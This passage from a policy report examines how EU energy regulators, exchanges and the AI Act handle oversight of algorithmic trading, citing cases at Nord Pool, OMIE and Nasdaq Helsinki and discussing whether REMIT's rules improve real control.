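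All of this applies whether a person or an algorithm made the error. *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the cases up to 2024 all seemed to involve human trading, although the risk of erroneous orders from algorithms was one of the main reasons for Article 5a. The duty to control algorithms is therefore based more on potential failures than on past ones.

### What exchanges can do

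Exchanges sometimes catch errors before they take effect. If Nord Pool's reasonability check flags a day-ahead order, the exchange's trading desk may phone the firm to ask whether the order is correct. If nobody answers, the auction may go ahead with the abnormal order. The guide therefore advises firms to give the exchange the right number for each team and to keep someone reachable near the closing time. The exchange runs the check on a best-effort basis, so a firm can't rely on a call.

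Some markets let firms change their orders after the auction price has been calculated. In December 2022 Nord Pool introduced a mechanism for the Baltic countries that reopens the order books if the price reaches a set threshold. This helps with extreme prices whatever their cause, but it wouldn't help with an error that moves the price from €60 to €90. Exchanges can also postpone an auction's closing time, as they did in June 2024, but they refused to correct the result of Kinect's bid in Finland.

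Exchanges can also restrict the flow of messages from algorithms. ACER reports that the Spanish regulator sanctioned three firms in 2024, in decisions open to appeal. The regulator alleged that the firms' bots sent the exchange OMIE a large number of fake orders that lacked the minimum details for validation. The alleged aim was to slow OMIE's system so that the firms' real orders would be first in the queue when extra export capacity to France became available.

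OMIE introduced controls on automated messages in April 2022, several months before the conduct in these cases began. From March 2023, the best price got priority in the queue instead of the first arrival, so traders had much less to gain from slowing the system. An operator watching for faults would not have stopped these bots, because they were apparently doing what their owners wanted.

An exchange can also punish its members. Nasdaq's Helsinki stock exchange reprimanded Citigroup and fined it €350,000 for the erroneous orders of May 2022, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. The British regulators' fines were far larger.

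In May 2026 ACER called for better surveillance by the companies that arrange trades, such as energy exchanges and brokers (NERC, *ACER welcomes NRAs’ REMIT enforcement and calls for targeted improvements in surveillance*). These companies sent 204 reports of suspected breaches in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and the reports improved in quality. But ACER found that the companies relied too heavily on basic monitoring tools and that their surveillance teams needed more independence.

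### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act's rules on human oversight almost certainly don't apply to an ordinary trading model. Article 14, which is meant to let people understand, override and stop an AI system, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of gas and electricity, but not trading.

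The reference to electricity covers only safety components, which protect equipment or people from harm. An AI system that prevents a battery from overheating might qualify. Software that decides when to sell the battery's energy normally wouldn't, even if a bad decision cost the owner millions. A firm that uses one system for both jobs would need legal advice. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the models' developers, so they wouldn't require a trading desk to supervise a language-model agent.

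### Real oversight or paperwork?

It is hard to tell how far these rules improve oversight, because they mostly produce documents. ACER emphasises that only 3% of registered firms had declared algorithmic trading by early 2026. Declaring it takes little more than a register entry, so if many firms that trade by algorithm have skipped this step, they may have neglected harder ones. But the figure does not measure whether operators can stop an algorithm in time, since a firm may have declared its algorithms and have nobody on call, or have excellent controls and an incomplete register entry.

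From 29 October 2027, firms will have to report which algorithm placed an order or made a trade, according to ACER. This should reveal firms that trade by algorithm without having declared it. ACER could also use the records to trace an hour of disorderly trading to a particular program. The records won't show whether an operator saw an alert or what that person did next.

Enforcement is slow. ACER had 453 possible REMIT breaches under review at the end of June 2026, the same number as three months earlier. Under the revised regulation, national regulators should process reports within a year if possible, and Litgrid's case took more than three times as long. A fine imposed years later may still deter other firms, but it comes too late to make a firm fix a weak procedure before the next error.

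The industry replies that detailed rules would exclude smaller firms without making trading much safer. Nord Pool and its co-authors repeat that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach, and warn that too much governance could become a barrier to entry for small and medium-sized companies. This concern is fair, because a firm with three traders can't staff an independent risk desk around the clock. But the companies making the argument would also save money by avoiding stricter rules, and many of them are large enough to afford the staff.

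Participants at a workshop that ACER and the European Commission held in June 2026 were divided over REMIT's new reporting rules. In ACER's *Main takeaways* (2026), 85% of voters called REMIT a cornerstone of the energy market, but only 56% agreed that the new rules would improve transparency and integrity. Of the 70 people who voted on a separate question, 73% wanted more automated surveillance of algorithmic trading, including with AI. Participants seem to have trusted regulators' software more than extra reporting by firms. The published results don't show how many voters came from industry, so they can't settle the dispute.

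EU policy is moving towards both stronger enforcement and lighter regulation. *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that ACER's second article on the subject, published in August, argued for keeping the efficiency gains from algorithms while making enforcement keep up with their speed and scale. Three months later, CEER (2026), an association of national energy regulators, commented on a European Commission package that aims to simplify financial regulation and reduce the burden on firms.

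Stricter rules wouldn't guarantee good oversight either. Britain's detailed financial rules were already in force when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings in 2022 and the covering desk failed to pass on others. The best parts of those rules can be tested, for example through a yearly trial of the continuity plan or a phone call outside trading hours. Article 5a already lets energy regulators ask for details of a firm's tests, so they could ask when the firm last practised stopping an algorithm at night, how long it took, and who covered the open position afterwards.
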